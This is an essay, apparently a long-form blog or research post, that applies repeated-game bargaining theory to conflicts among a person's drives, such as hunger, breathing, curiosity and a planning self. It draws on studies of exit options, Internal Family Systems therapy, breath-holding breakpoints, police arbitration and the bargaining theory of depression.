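People rarely used the worst exits, as predicted. But they began to leave in large numbers when leaving paid $1.05, which is below the security level. Some may have been cautious and preferred a guaranteed $1.05 to mutual defection, which paid $1.00 nine times out of ten and $2.50 otherwise.

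More surprisingly, having an exit raised first-round cooperation from 48.5 percent to an average of 62.6 percent. Even an exit worth $0.75 had this effect, although in theory it should have changed nothing. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option may have helped people think ahead. The result counts against assuming that locked-in people will cooperate more in practice, but it doesn't refute the calculation with the prisoner's dilemma, which concerns the patience that cooperation requires. These players faced a discount factor of 0.8, high enough in theory for near-full cooperation in every treatment except the one with an exit worth $1.35.

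The advantage faded where people used the exit. By the fifth round, cooperation was 36 percent without an exit and 37 percent with one worth $1.25, if pairs that had split up are counted as not cooperating. With the $0.75 exit it was still 51 percent. The other treatments had only one session each, so their figures are less reliable.

How the partners divided the proceeds of a split mattered more than the split's average value. When the partner who left received $1.25 and the other $0.75, 89 percent of first-round choices in the later games were to leave. When the partner who had cooperated more received the $1.25, 89 percent of first-round choices were to cooperate.

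Other experiments give more support to lock-in. In *Better stuck together or free to go?* (Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener, 2017), pairs chose in each period between a joint project and private ones. Higher barriers to leaving the joint project raised welfare but did not change how much people contributed while in it. With low barriers, people left too often, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave first. In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, pairs who had to stay together also earned more on average than pairs who could separate and find new partners. But the free pairs who stayed together for a long time did better than the average bound pair.

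That exception suggests that freedom helps people find good partners. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, found something similar in an evolutionary model, where the option to leave and find someone else could maintain more cooperation than reciprocity between partners who could not leave. A drive has no other partners to choose from, so it does not lose this advantage by being locked in.

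### What hunger can count on

To give a component a security level, a theorist has to say what it can obtain even if every other component works against it.

Hunger can obtain very little by itself. People on hunger strike have starved to death with food available. Hunger's payoff is relief, and although it may distract people and make them miserable, that brings relief only if they respond by eating. The definition of a security level assumes that the rest of the agent will not respond this way. Making the rest of the agent suffer may be a useful threat, but it does not guarantee hunger any relief.

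The drive to breathe is in a much stronger position. Someone who holds their breath long enough will either give up or pass out and start breathing again. Similarly, a person determined to stay awake eventually nods off. These drives have security levels well above zero because the rest of the agent cannot, through willpower alone, block the behaviour that satisfies them.

Curiosity is probably somewhere in between. A person can decide not to open a letter but will find it hard not to wonder what it says. If guessing is satisfying in itself, curiosity can get at least that satisfaction while the letter stays closed, but if guessing only makes the person more eager to know, curiosity's security level may be no higher than hunger's.

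It isn't obvious that a suppressed memory has a payoff at all. A theorist could define its payoff as how often the person recalls it. Its security level would then be how often it comes back despite the person's best efforts to keep it out. This definition is clear, but it doesn't show that the memory gains anything by coming back.

A security level also depends on the situation. A mouse's hunger could not secure any eating in a cage without food, whatever it could secure if food were there.

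### Silencing a component

If the rest of the agent can silence a component completely, its security level is close to zero. The folk theorem then allows almost any treatment of it if the parties are patient. This looks like the problem with giving a drive an endowment of zero.

A security level depends on what the others could do, but they will do it only if it is feasible and in their interest. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are a planner and hunger, and the planner can also silence hunger for a day. This move gives hunger 0 whatever hunger does, at a loss of 1 to the planner. Adding it lowers hunger's security level from 1 to 0.

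Suppose the planner silences hunger for a while and is rewarded with a return to cooperation, which gives each of them 7. On silent days, hunger gets 0 and the planner gets −1. Let s be the weight of those days in the discounted average. Hunger then averages 7(1 − s), and the planner averages 7(1 − s) − s, or 7 − 8s. The planner can get at least 1 by defecting instead, so it will silence hunger only if s is at most 3/4. Hunger therefore gets at least 1.75. Mutual defection is a harsher punishment because it gives hunger only 1, so the power to silence hunger adds nothing to the planner's threats.

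The planner could push hunger below 1 if the planner received a better reward afterwards, such as a run of days on which it got 9 and hunger got 0. The folk theorem implies that a suitable reward exists if both are patient enough. The planner's loss from silencing hunger therefore protects hunger more reliably in an impatient agent.

A component has stronger protection when the others share its payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin describe three players who each choose one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so each player's security level is 0. Yet no credible plan gives them less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

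Whatever the three players plan to do, at least two of them must each have a probability of at least 1/2 of choosing the same option. The third player can choose that option too and match both with a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Some player can therefore always get at least 1/4 today, followed by at least the worst equilibrium payoff. If that worst payoff were below 1/4, this player would abandon the plan.

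When players' payoffs rise and fall together, they can't discipline one another, because anything that hurts one of them hurts them all. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) showed that the folk theorem holds as long as no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoffs are a rescaled version of another's. Components that share a body have many interests in common, but their payoffs are seldom equivalent. Hunger and the planner both lose if the person dies, for example, but they have different preferences about eating cake.

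Two components may come closer to this when they want the same thing for different reasons. A taste for financial security and a fear of poverty in old age, for example, might both depend only on the balance of a savings account. For such cases, Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, use Quan Wen's "effective minmax", which lets whichever of the allied players is best placed make the reply and counts the result for all of them. If the person manages to ignore the taste for security, the fear may still move money into the account, and both benefit.

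A component has much less protection if it has no such ally and the other components lose little by silencing it. If silencing hunger raised the planner's payoff by 1 or more instead of lowering it by 1, the planner could do so every day without any reward. For example, someone who wants to stop eating biscuits at midnight can leave them out of the weekly shop. Even if the craving returns every night, there will be no biscuits at home and the shops will be shut.

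## Taking control of behaviour

The most obvious thing a component could do instead of leaving is take control of the agent's behaviour. Someone who keeps biscuits off the shopping list and resolves in the morning to stop eating them may still get out of bed at midnight and finish a packet that a guest brought. If hunger is a component, it has stopped bargaining with the planner and is directing the person's behaviour itself.

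### Parts that take over

The idea is central to Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz founded. IFS therapists treat the mind as a set of "parts", ideally led by a calm core called the Self. According to an outline of the therapy, *Basic Assumptions of the IFS Model*, parts that have lost trust in the Self's leadership "blend" with it or take it over. Some parts, called exiles, carry the pain of past trauma. Other parts, called managers, arrange daily life to avoid stirring up the exiles. If something does stir them up, parts called firefighters try to suppress the pain, for example by drinking or binge eating.

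In *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'* (Kseib, 2021), Schwartz says that firefighters act immediately and don't care about the damage to a person's body or relationships. In participation-constraint terms, a firefighter has a discount factor close to zero, so the person would still binge tonight even if the other parts threatened the firefighter with a month of strict dieting.

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Kaj Sotala (2019) turned this into a design for a robot. Its subagents submit thoughts, feelings and intentions to a shared workspace, which holds one of them at a time. At each step a lottery chooses which one, with each candidate's chance proportional to its votes. The robot acts on an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps. A planning subagent has few votes, while a fear gets more votes the more strongly something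 sets it off.

Sotala gives no numbers, but the rule makes it easier to block an action than to carry one out. Suppose an intention has to win three draws in a row. A craving with two thirds of the votes wins any given three draws with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. Opponents with the other third therefore block it about 70 percent of the time, although they would win all three draws themselves only about 4 percent of the time. Over a long evening with many draws, the craving will probably win three in a row.

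In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Sotala adds a mechanism from neuroscience. On one model of the basal ganglia, a brain region that helps to select actions, different systems send competing bids, and a strong bid leads the region to inhibit the others. Sotala imagines someone eating in a restaurant that suddenly fills with velociraptors. Until then, the hunger system's bids have inhibited the threat system. As the threat system's bid grows, it weakens the hunger system's bid and so reduces that inhibition, and control passes abruptly to the threat system.

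*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, from a research project mentored by Richard Ngo, describes how a preference can take over a person's attention. Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. He thinks little about either preference until his family serves chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses may then keep coming to mind as guilt, until he gives money to an animal charity or is especially attentive to his relatives. The post calls it a "power-grab" when a preference becomes salient in this way.

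Ngo also draws on IFS in *Resolving internal conflicts*, where he argues that people can settle such conflicts by finding the fear behind them and showing that the feared outcome won't happen. If he is right, the therapy works by making control less valuable to the frightened part, and no penalty is needed.

### What the reports support

These accounts rest mainly on what people say about themselves. Schwartz told Kseib that he began with a study of family therapy for 30 adolescents with bulimia, and that the results were disappointing. When he asked his clients what kept them in the same cycles, they started talking about parts. In one typical report, a part attacked the client and called them names whenever something went wrong in the family.

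There is little research on Internal Family Systems therapy. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, found only three studies that gave it some support, about 30 years after Schwartz developed it. They also worry that dividing the self into parts could harm people who already struggle to tell what is real. Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, enrolled 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder in a 16-week programme, and 24 completed the study. Patients reported fewer symptoms and more self-compassion afterwards, but the study had no untreated group for comparison. Even a large randomised trial would show only whether the therapy helps, not whether parts take control of behaviour, because patients could benefit from talking to their parts even if no part had ever taken control.

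Sotala reports finding IFS useful but admits there is little peer-reviewed evidence for it. The robot design also gives a reason to distrust introspection. One of its subagents constructs an account of what the robot has done, but it has information only about intentions and actions, not about which subagent produced them. If people work the same way, someone who says "my anxiety took over" is guessing about which part of them was in control.

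### Holding one's breath

Breathing is a better test because an observer can see when it stops and starts. The planner decides to hold the breath, and breathing resumes at what physiologists call the breakpoint.

Adults almost never hold their breath until they pass out, as Parkes (2006) reports in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint*. In *Brainstem Respiratory Center Dysfunction in Persons With Epilepsy* (2026), 21 healthy volunteers held their breath after breathing in for an average of 46 seconds, with a range of 25 to 98.

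People holding their breath normally stop well before they are in danger. Parkes cites measurements from five people who held their breath with full lungs. By the breakpoint, the oxygen pressure in their lungs had fallen from the normal level of about 100 mmHg to 62, and the carbon dioxide pressure had risen from about 40 to 54. People lose consciousness when oxygen pressure in the blood falls below about 27 mmHg, or carbon dioxide pressure reaches between 90 and 120.

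The evidence indicates that breathing does not resume at a fixed level of oxygen or carbon dioxide. People who breathe pure oxygen beforehand hold their breath almost twice as long, but their oxygen is still around 553 mmHg at the breakpoint. People who start short of oxygen continue until it is between 24 and 43 mmHg. Carbon dioxide at the breakpoint also varies widely, with averages from 48 to 71 mmHg across studies in which people had lowered theirs in advance.

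An experiment that Fowler published in 1954 is even harder to explain by a fixed threshold. Eight people held their breath to the breakpoint and then took eight breaths of a gas with so little oxygen and so much carbon dioxide that it made their condition worse. They could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds, and they did it again after eight more breaths of the same gas. The oxygen saturation of their blood was 3 percent below normal at the first breakpoint, 10 percent below at the second and 12 percent below at the third. Later researchers found that trying to breathe in against a closed airway was enough to allow another hold.

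McCulloch, Gebhart and Schroer (2021), in *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point*, found no fixed level of carbon dioxide either. They asked 16 people to put their faces in water and hold their breath until they felt the urge to breathe. The participants lasted 59 seconds on average with full lungs and 32 seconds after a normal breath out, although their carbon dioxide at the end was about the same. McCulloch and colleagues suggest that stretch receptors in the lungs delay the urge. However, Parkes cites transplant patients who had lost the nerve connections from their lungs and still held their breath as long as other people.

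Nobody knows exactly what causes the breakpoint. Parkes suspects that a tired diaphragm sends signals that make the urge to breathe irresistible, but in a later article, *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?*, he calls this idea "largely speculative". Anaesthetising the nerves to the diaphragm roughly doubled how long three volunteers could hold their breath, but they still started breathing again before passing out.

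The planner's control is incomplete even during a breath-hold. In ten volunteers who held their breath for several minutes, the heartbeat kept speeding up and slowing down in a pattern that the brain's breathing rhythm normally produces. Parkes concludes that people can't voluntarily stop the breathing rhythm and only keep it from moving the chest.

The final breath is less clearly a takeover. Parkes regards it as usually involuntary. McCulloch and colleagues describe the diaphragm starting to contract involuntarily at the physiological breaking point, but some people keep holding through a "struggle phase" until they decide to give up. On this description, the drive to breathe makes holding so unpleasant that the planner gives in. Distractions such as squeezing a ball or doing mental arithmetic lengthen a hold by 13 to 19 percent, which suggests that tolerance of discomfort matters. This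 doesn't show that the final breath is voluntary, since a distraction might also delay an involuntary one.

It is similarly unclear whether a person who eats the packet of biscuits has lost control or has decided to accept 600 calories in order to sleep. In the second case, the planner has made a concession to avoid hunger's threat, a sleepless night.

### What a takeover is worth

A component that tries to take control may fail, and trying may be costly even if it succeeds. Let p be the chance of success, W the value of being in control, L the payoff from losing and k the cost of trying. Then

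value of trying = pW + (1 − p)L − k

Suppose hunger has a 0.3 chance of getting the person out of bed, the biscuits are worth 10 to it, losing is worth nothing, and the effort of trying takes 1 off the result either way. Trying is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 − 1 = 2 on average, with hunger ending up with 9 if it wins and −1 if it loses. If only tonight mattered, hunger would try whenever keeping to the diet gave it less than 2.

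The chance of success can change quickly, so a single number for the value of a takeover can be misleading unless it comes with a time. Early in a breath-hold, the drive to breathe has almost no chance of overriding the planner. If p is 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, trying is worth −0.5. A minute later, p might be 0.95, and trying would be worth 8.5.

Losing can also have a value other than zero. Bob might eat the chicken, against his vegan preference, and then give money to an animal charity. If the donation is worth 2 to that preference, the value of trying rises from 2 to 3.4. If hunger tries and fails to get the biscuits, and the planner responds with a stricter diet worth −2 to hunger, trying is worth only 0.6.

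### The morning after

A component that takes over behaviour doesn't keep control for long. Sotala quotes Marvin Minsky's argument in *The Society of Mind* that people wouldn't survive a day if any one of their mental agencies could seize control and keep it. For example, if the agency for work could switch off sleep, it would soon wear out the body.

The value of a takeover therefore fills only one of the two places on the right side of the participation constraint. It is a deviation payoff. In per-period terms, hunger keeps to the diet if

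payoff from the diet ≥ (1 − β) × 2 + β × f

where f is hunger's fallback payoff. The contest formula doesn't determine f.

Suppose the diet gives hunger 1.5 per day and β is 0.8. For simplicity, suppose also that the planner responds the same way whether or not the raid succeeds.

| What follows the attempt | f | Value of deviating | Does hunger keep to the diet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner suppresses hunger completely | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
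| The person regrets it and resumes the old diet | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |
| The planner adopts a new rule that allows biscuits | 2 | 2.0 | No |

The first night's contest is the same in every row, so hunger's decision depends entirely on what happens afterwards. Regret alone doesn't deter hunger, because it gets the value of the attempt and then returns to its previous diet.

A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives an example of suppression in which someone gets drunk at a party and feels terrible the next day. The motivation to be productive now has a reason to weaken the motivation to drink, which cares too little about the future to resist, so the drinking should eventually stop. Yet many people keep drinking for years. The commenter suggests that the motivation to drink is hard to suppress completely and isn't entirely short-sighted. It may, for instance, have become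 part of how these people see themselves.

Sotala's example of a new rule is less favourable to the planner. Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so a protective subagent makes him agree to whatever they ask. As an adult he takes on far too much, but refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from anyone who might ask him for something. The second protector limits the damage the first one does, but the planner has not regained control.

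After the drive to breathe ends a breath-hold, the planner can start another, as it did in Fowler's volunteers within eight breaths. Ending one hold did not change the terms of the next.

### Taking over again and again

A takeover can provide a fallback if the component can repeat it. If hunger can try every night on the same terms, it averages 2 per night for as long as the dispute lasts, so f is also 2, and the diet has to give hunger at least 2 per day. In general, a component that can take over repeatedly has a lasting fallback equal to its average share of control, minus what it loses by fighting for it. Without that loss, the fallback resembles the random-dictator point, where a lottery decides which party gets its way.

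This fallback is a deadlock payoff, because hunger can raid the kitchen tonight and still reach an agreement with the planner tomorrow. Suppose the planner wins the other 70 percent of the time, values a night of control at 10 and also loses 1 per night to the struggle. It then averages 6 and hunger averages 2, for a total of 8. If they agreed to divide control without fighting, the total would be 10. Splitting the gain of 2 equally gives hunger 3 and the planner 7, which is what each would average if fighting caused no loss.

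The reply works well for breathing. The drive to breathe soon ends each breath-hold, however many the planner starts. According to *Wavelet Analysis of Respiratory Muscle sEMG Signals during the Physiological Breakpoint*, a 2023 pilot study, only highly trained breath-holders reach the point at which they would lose consciousness. For everyone else, the drive's share of control is about as large as it needs to be.

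Hunger's chance of success, p, depends more on what the planner does between contests. After one raid, the planner can throw out the remaining biscuits. If p falls to 0.1, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, and below that hunger does better not to try. Hunger can therefore rely only on its security level, and a record of midnight raids over the past year tends to overstate its fallback because the planner was still buying biscuits then.

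The same average share of control is also worth more to some components than to others. A planner in charge for three days out of ten can save money on those days, but the other drives can spend it on the remaining seven, whereas they can't undo a meal eaten while hunger was in charge.

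## Withholding effort

A component too weak to take control from the planner can still withhold its own effort. A novelist who has planned an evening of writing may sit at the desk until midnight and write nothing. If curiosity is a component and the book needs it, the planner has kept control of the body without getting the work done.

### Police who could not strike

From 1968, New Jersey let its police officers bargain collectively but did not let them strike. Under a 1977 law, deadlocked pay talks went to an arbitrator, who had to choose either the union's final offer or the town's. Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, used 383 of these rulings in 255 towns and cities to compare how officers worked after winning and after losing. Before the rulings, the winners and losers had solved similar numbers of crimes.

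After the rulings, the gap in crimes solved by arrest between places where the police had won and places where they had lost widened by about 16 a month per 100,000 residents, or 12 percent. It opened after a few months and lasted about a year or longer. Arrests rose where the police had won and fell where they had lost, but every case ended in a ruling, so Mas could not tell how much of the gap came from winning and how much from losing. The gap came mainly from assaults, robberies and property crimes, while arrests for murder and rape hardly changed.

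For 40 of the cases, Mas could also follow the people arrested through the courts. They were equally likely to be convicted whichever side had won. But among people facing the same charges, the chance of going to jail rose by about 5 percentage points after a police win, relative to a loss, and the sentences of those convicted rose by about five months. Mas suggests that officers who had lost gathered less evidence or passed less of it to prosecutors.

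Reported crime rose by about 5.5 percent after the police lost. This estimate is imprecise, and Mas could not rule out that crime had changed just as much where they had won.

The officers could have resigned, but the size of the forces did not change noticeably after the rulings. They stayed and did less work. Their effort depended on how far the raise fell short of what they could reasonably have expected, not on the size of the raise itself. The two offers usually differed by only about 1.5 percentage points.

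This looks more like disappointment than bargaining. The contracts ran for about two years, so solving fewer burglaries could not improve the current one. If the officers hoped to frighten the town before the next negotiation, they had little success. Mas calculates that a typical town could have avoided arbitration by conceding about $75,000, and that losing the police's goodwill led to about 154 extra crimes. A town that refused to settle was acting as if preventing a crime was worth less than $487. Mas suggests that many of the crimes were minor, or that town managers overlooked the connection, in which case withholding effort gave the police no leverage over them.

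### A party that can choose only its effort

Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, models a party that has no exit: a weak client state dominated by a powerful one, the hegemon. The client starts each year with some level of strength, s, such as its capacity to collect taxes and keep order. The hegemon sees s and chooses how much to extract, x. The client sees x and chooses how much effort, e, to put into governing. Effort strengthens the client for the following year, and extraction weakens it. If its strength falls below a minimum, the client state collapses permanently, leaving the hegemon nothing to extract.

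Suppose that the client's strength next year is s + e − x, where s is its strength this year, e is its effort and x is what the hegemon takes. The minimum strength is 4, and the client starts at 10. If the client puts in 2 every year, the hegemon can take 8 in the first year, which leaves 4, and 2 in every later year. If the client puts in only 1, the hegemon can take 7 and then 1 a year, because in the long run it can't take more than the client puts in.

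The client chooses its effort by comparing what a little more would cost with what it would bring the client later:

marginal cost of effort = δ × (value to the client of a bit more strength next year) × (strength added by a bit more effort)

where δ is the discount factor. The harm that extraction does to the client this year does not appear in this equation. A client in Kirk's model never slacks off to punish the hegemon. It stops working when it would not get to keep the benefits. If the hegemon took every gain, extra strength would be worth nothing to the client, and its effort would fall to zero. Short of that, harsher extraction could even make the client work harder, if a weaker state has more to gain from each improvement.

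The hegemon holds back only because it would lose future income if the client collapsed. Let ū be the largest gain or loss possible in one period, p the smallest chance that an unsafe demand causes a collapse, and M the loss from a collapse. An unsafe demand yields at most ū − pM, and a safe one yields at least −ū, so the safe demand is better whenever M is greater than 2ū/p. If ū is 10 and p is 0.1, the safe demand is better whenever the loss from a collapse is greater than 200.

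This limit protects little beyond the client's existence. Kirk considers the arrangements that avoid collapse and for which no alternative would be better for both parties, then selects the one the hegemon likes best. If unrestrained extraction would destroy the client, the hegemon takes as much as the client can survive losing. Giving the client a small outside option barely changes the result.

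Kirk suggests how researchers might measure the variables in the model but does not test the model on data. It fits some components better than the police study does. Suppose s is a novelist's stock of ideas. The planner extracts ideas by putting them into books, and curiosity supplies new ones. The planner can write quickly for a while by using up old ideas, but after that it can publish only as fast as curiosity supplies more. If the planner turns every walk and conversation into research for the next book, curiosity may get nothing from its own discoveries and stop making them.

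### Burnout as bankruptcy

Anna Salamon (2024), in *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*, describes willpower as a kind of credit. A person's conscious, verbal planner can get the rest of the psyche to do things that seem pointless to it, such as going on a series of disappointing first dates, but each date uses up some of the planner's credit. If the dates lead to a good long-term relationship, the planner gets back more credit than it used. If its plans keep failing to benefit the rest of the psyche, the planner goes "credibility-broke" and the person burns out.

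Salamon gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how even a sensible planner can run out of credit. Suppose it starts with a credit of 10, each date uses up 2, and one date in ten leads to a relationship, which is worth 30. A date then returns 3 on average, which is more than it uses. But the planner has only enough credit for five dates, and the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A planner with a credit of 40 would have enough for twenty dates, and the chance that all twenty fail is only 12 percent.

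Other planners run out of willpower because they stop asking whether their plans are good for the rest of the psyche. Salamon compares them to characters in Ayn Rand's novels who inherit a fortune and spend it on projects that create nothing of value. The upside in her title is that people with almost no willpower left can more easily find out what motivates them, since they can do little else.

In this model, the rest of the psyche withholds only its cooperation with the planner's projects. It still goes for a walk when restless and eats when hungry, so the planner loses much more from burnout than the rest of the psyche does. The refusal also need not involve a demand, just as a bank that turns down a bankrupt customer isn't holding out for better terms.

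Salamon calls this a toy model and says it has helped at least a couple of people. She still uses it often and mentions it in conversation about once a week, but describes it as "useful but incorrect somehow or leaving something out". A reader who had experienced something like burnout also found it helpful but incomplete. Salamon thinks the model fails partly to explain why the pieces of a mind sometimes hold together as a "me" or behind a project. She spent several weeks on a follow-up about pride but had not managed to supply that explanation.

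### Depression as a labour strike

In *The Bargaining Model of Depression* (2003), the anthropologist Edward Hagen argues that depression evolved as a way to bargain, and that major depression "functions somewhat like a labor strike". It usually follows a serious setback, and its typical symptom is a loss of interest in almost everything. If a person's efforts benefit others but not that person, becoming less productive may force the others to offer better terms, whether or not the person intends it.

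Hagen (2002), in *Depression as bargaining*, says that people can gain by withholding benefits when social constraints prevent them from abandoning a demanding joint venture, such as raising a child. Smith, Rosenström and Hagen (2022), in *Strength is negatively associated with depression*, explain why others might believe that someone who withdraws is in need. People who benefit a lot from a relationship would lose more by withdrawing from it than people who get almost nothing from it. Withdrawal is therefore better evidence of need than a complaint, which anyone can make.

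Hagen tested the theory on 240 mothers and fathers of new babies. If depression is a strike, a depressed parent's spouse should take on more of the childcare. Mothers reported a larger increase in childcare when the father was more depressed, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation for fathers with depressed wives was 0.42, but it was not quite statistically significant and was based on 16 men, because Hagen had left out 42 who reported no change. Neither parent did more housework when the other was depressed. The parents answered only one survey, so it isn't possible to tell from the results whether the depression came before the help.

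Hagen also predicted that, among 45 mothers whose pregnancies were unplanned or unwanted, those who felt less free to end the pregnancy would be more depressed. He measured this freedom by how much they thought an abortion would have damaged their relationship with their partner. The prediction held among the 23 who gave less than the highest possible rating, but the 22 who gave the highest were no more depressed than the others. Hagen suggests that these 22 had little hope of bargaining successfully. That may be right, but they also felt least able to leave the arrangement, so the theory should have applied to them most clearly.

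Later tests are less direct. Hagen and Rosenström (2016), in *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, reasoned that physically strong people can get their way through anger, while weaker people have to withhold benefits. In a national survey of American adults, people with a stronger grip were less likely to be depressed, and grip strength accounted for an estimated 63 percent of the sex difference in depression. The link between strength and depression was no longer significant after they controlled for physical health. Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis on new data and got 38 percent. Even if strength protects people from depression, this doesn't show that depressed people are withholding anything.

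Whether depression brings help is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who read about people in trouble were more willing to help someone who was depressed than someone who was crying. But in *Social Support and Symptoms of Depression in Late Life*, older adults with more depressive symptoms had less social support two years later. In *Associations between constructs related to social relationships and mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, two of the ten studies on practical help found that people who received more of it were less depressed, and three found the opposite. These findings don't refute the theory, since real strikes sometimes fail too, but a strategy that usually drove helpers away would be unlikely to evolve.

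Wolpert (2008), in *Depression in an evolutionary context*, accepts that sadness is useful and may serve as a plea for sympathy. He argues that theories like Hagen's do not explain severe depression, which is disabling. He compares it to cancer, as a normal process that has got out of control. He adds that purely biological causes can bring it on. For example, doctors who prescribe interferon for hepatitis also give antidepressants to prevent depression. If depression were a strike in response to bad treatment, a drug should not be able to cause it.

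### A strike inside one person

Hagen's theory is about a whole person bargaining with other people, so even if it is correct, it does not follow that a component can strike against the rest of its agent.

His explanation depends on natural selection. People who won better terms from their families could have had more surviving children. A drive has no children of its own and normally shares the reproductive success of the person it belongs to, so selection would not generally favour a drive that got better terms at that person's expense. Learning might favour such a drive instead. If losing interest in work has repeatedly led to a day off, a person may come to lose interest more easily.

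If one component of a person withheld its effort, only the activities that depend on it should suffer. A novelist whose curiosity withheld effort, for example, should stop having ideas for her book but still enjoy dinner. A depressed person loses interest in almost everything, including food, friends and hobbies. Withheld effort by one component would fit depression only if that component supplied something every activity needs, such as general motivation.

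Withholding effort may not be necessary as a signal either. Families can doubt whether someone needs help because they can't feel what that person feels, but a planner that shares a brain with curiosity might already know how curiosity is being treated. Still, people are often surprised by how much they dislike a job, so some components may need to stop work before the planner learns what they want.

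### Strike or exhaustion

Mental fatigue may be a more everyday example of a strike. On a bargaining interpretation, when someone can't concentrate after six hours of dull work, some of their components have stopped contributing because they have gained nothing from it. Other theories explain this lapse without bargaining.

People may withhold effort because the brain runs short of something. In Roy Baumeister's theory of ego depletion, willpower is a limited resource that people use up, and he suggested that the resource was glucose. According to the writer Scott Young, the theory's findings replicated poorly and the glucose explanation proved implausible. Energy could still matter in a subtler way. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists it among several factors that might lead a person to stop, along with the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

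That last cost is central to *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, by Kurzban and colleagues. They argue that the feeling of effort measures what a person gives up by using mental machinery for a hard task when it could be doing something else. As *Feeling the force* explains, daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding, and a hard task leaves less room for it than an easy one does. If the reward for the task is fixed, continuing becomes less worthwhile as time passes, and the person withdraws effort. This calculation needs only one agent with one set of preferences. *Feeling the force* treats fatigue from lack of sleep as a separate condition, so a person could have both kinds of fatigue at once.

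Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, argue that people experience effort when they resist a signal such as hunger, pain or fatigue. They reject the idea that effort measures a cost. If someone cycling up a steep hill to a party learns that Beyoncé is there, the ride becomes far more worthwhile than anything else the cyclist could do, but it still feels hard. If Holton and Holton are right, a large reward may keep a tired person working without making the tiredness go away. The planner would be overriding the fatigue, and no component would have agreed to new terms.

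In *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, 18 people rated their exhaustion after exerting effort. They felt more exhausted when the effort had been longer or harder, but the amount of pay made no significant difference. This is some evidence that exhaustion is not a component's protest about its terms, since better pay should have eased such a protest. However, the money went to the whole person, and a component with no interest in money would have had no reason to stop withholding effort.

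A reaction to disappointed expectations also doesn't prove that anyone is bargaining. In *Worth the work?*, Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023) found that how much two monkeys disliked a given effort depended on the effort they had experienced before. The monkeys were not negotiating a contract, but they judged their work against a reference point, as the New Jersey police did.

The easiest way to tell a strike from exhaustion is to give the person an equally demanding task that the reluctant component enjoys. If the novelist is out of energy, a difficult chess problem should go as badly as the book, but if curiosity is on strike, it should still work well on the chess problem. A good night's sleep is another test, because it restores energy but leaves the terms unchanged.

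Neither test clearly distinguishes a strike from opportunity cost, because the chess problem might be a better use of the novelist's attention. To tell them apart, we have to keep the work and the reward the same while removing the planner's power to make concessions. Suppose the novelist's planner could have shortened the working day, but an editor now fixes the hours for a month. Curiosity can no longer get a shorter day by stopping work, so a strike aimed at shorter hours should end.

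| Change | Out of energy | Something else is worth more | Curiosity is on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally hard chess problem | Goes badly | Goes well | Goes well |
| A night's sleep, on the same terms | The book resumes | The book may resume | The book stays stalled |
| The same work and reward, but no possible concession | The book stays stalled | The book stays stalled | The book resumes |

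The last test could miss a strike meant to influence next month's hours. It would also miss a component that behaved like the New Jersey police, who kept doing less when they had nothing to gain from the current contract. For the planner, though, the book is equally late whether curiosity is demoralised or bargaining.

### The value of a replacement

Suppose that curiosity's help with the novel is worth 10 a day to the planner. Helping takes 1 from curiosity, because it has to chase details for the plot when it would prefer to wander. In return, the planner allows some aimless reading, which gives curiosity 4 and takes 4 from the planner. Curiosity has a net gain of 3 a day, and the planner has a net gain of 6.

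If curiosity takes the reading time but does no work, it gets 4 that day. This is its deviation payoff, and it gains only the 1 it saves on effort. Once the planner notices and cancels the reading, neither gets anything from the other. Both remain in the same person and can make a new deal tomorrow, so what each gets in the meantime is a deadlock payoff. Withheld effort should therefore be treated mainly as a fallback.

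A habit or a repeated takeover gives a component some benefit during a dispute. Withholding effort is unusual because it may give curiosity nothing, and it works by making the dispute worse for the planner. How much worse depends on whether the planner can get the work done another way, such as by writing to a formula or relying on the fear of missing a deadline.

Let r be the value to the planner of the best replacement, after subtracting what the replacement costs. Working together creates 10 − 1 = 9. If the two split whatever remains after their deadlock payoffs, curiosity gets (9 − r)/2:

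| Value of the replacement, r | Curiosity gets | The planner gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

The two would agree on the original deal, with 3 for curiosity and 6 for the planner, if the replacement were worth 3. If it were worth 9, the planner would have no reason to offer curiosity anything, even if curiosity stopped work forever. If curiosity could daydream while idle, and this were worth 1 to it, its share would rise by half a point.

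Hagen's theory has the same condition. One situation in which he expects a strike to be worthwhile is when each party has a monopoly on something essential. Hagen and Rosenström say that withdrawal works only for people whose contributions others value. Econlib (2006), summarising the theory for economists, adds that families in the past could not easily hire someone to replace an unhappy member.

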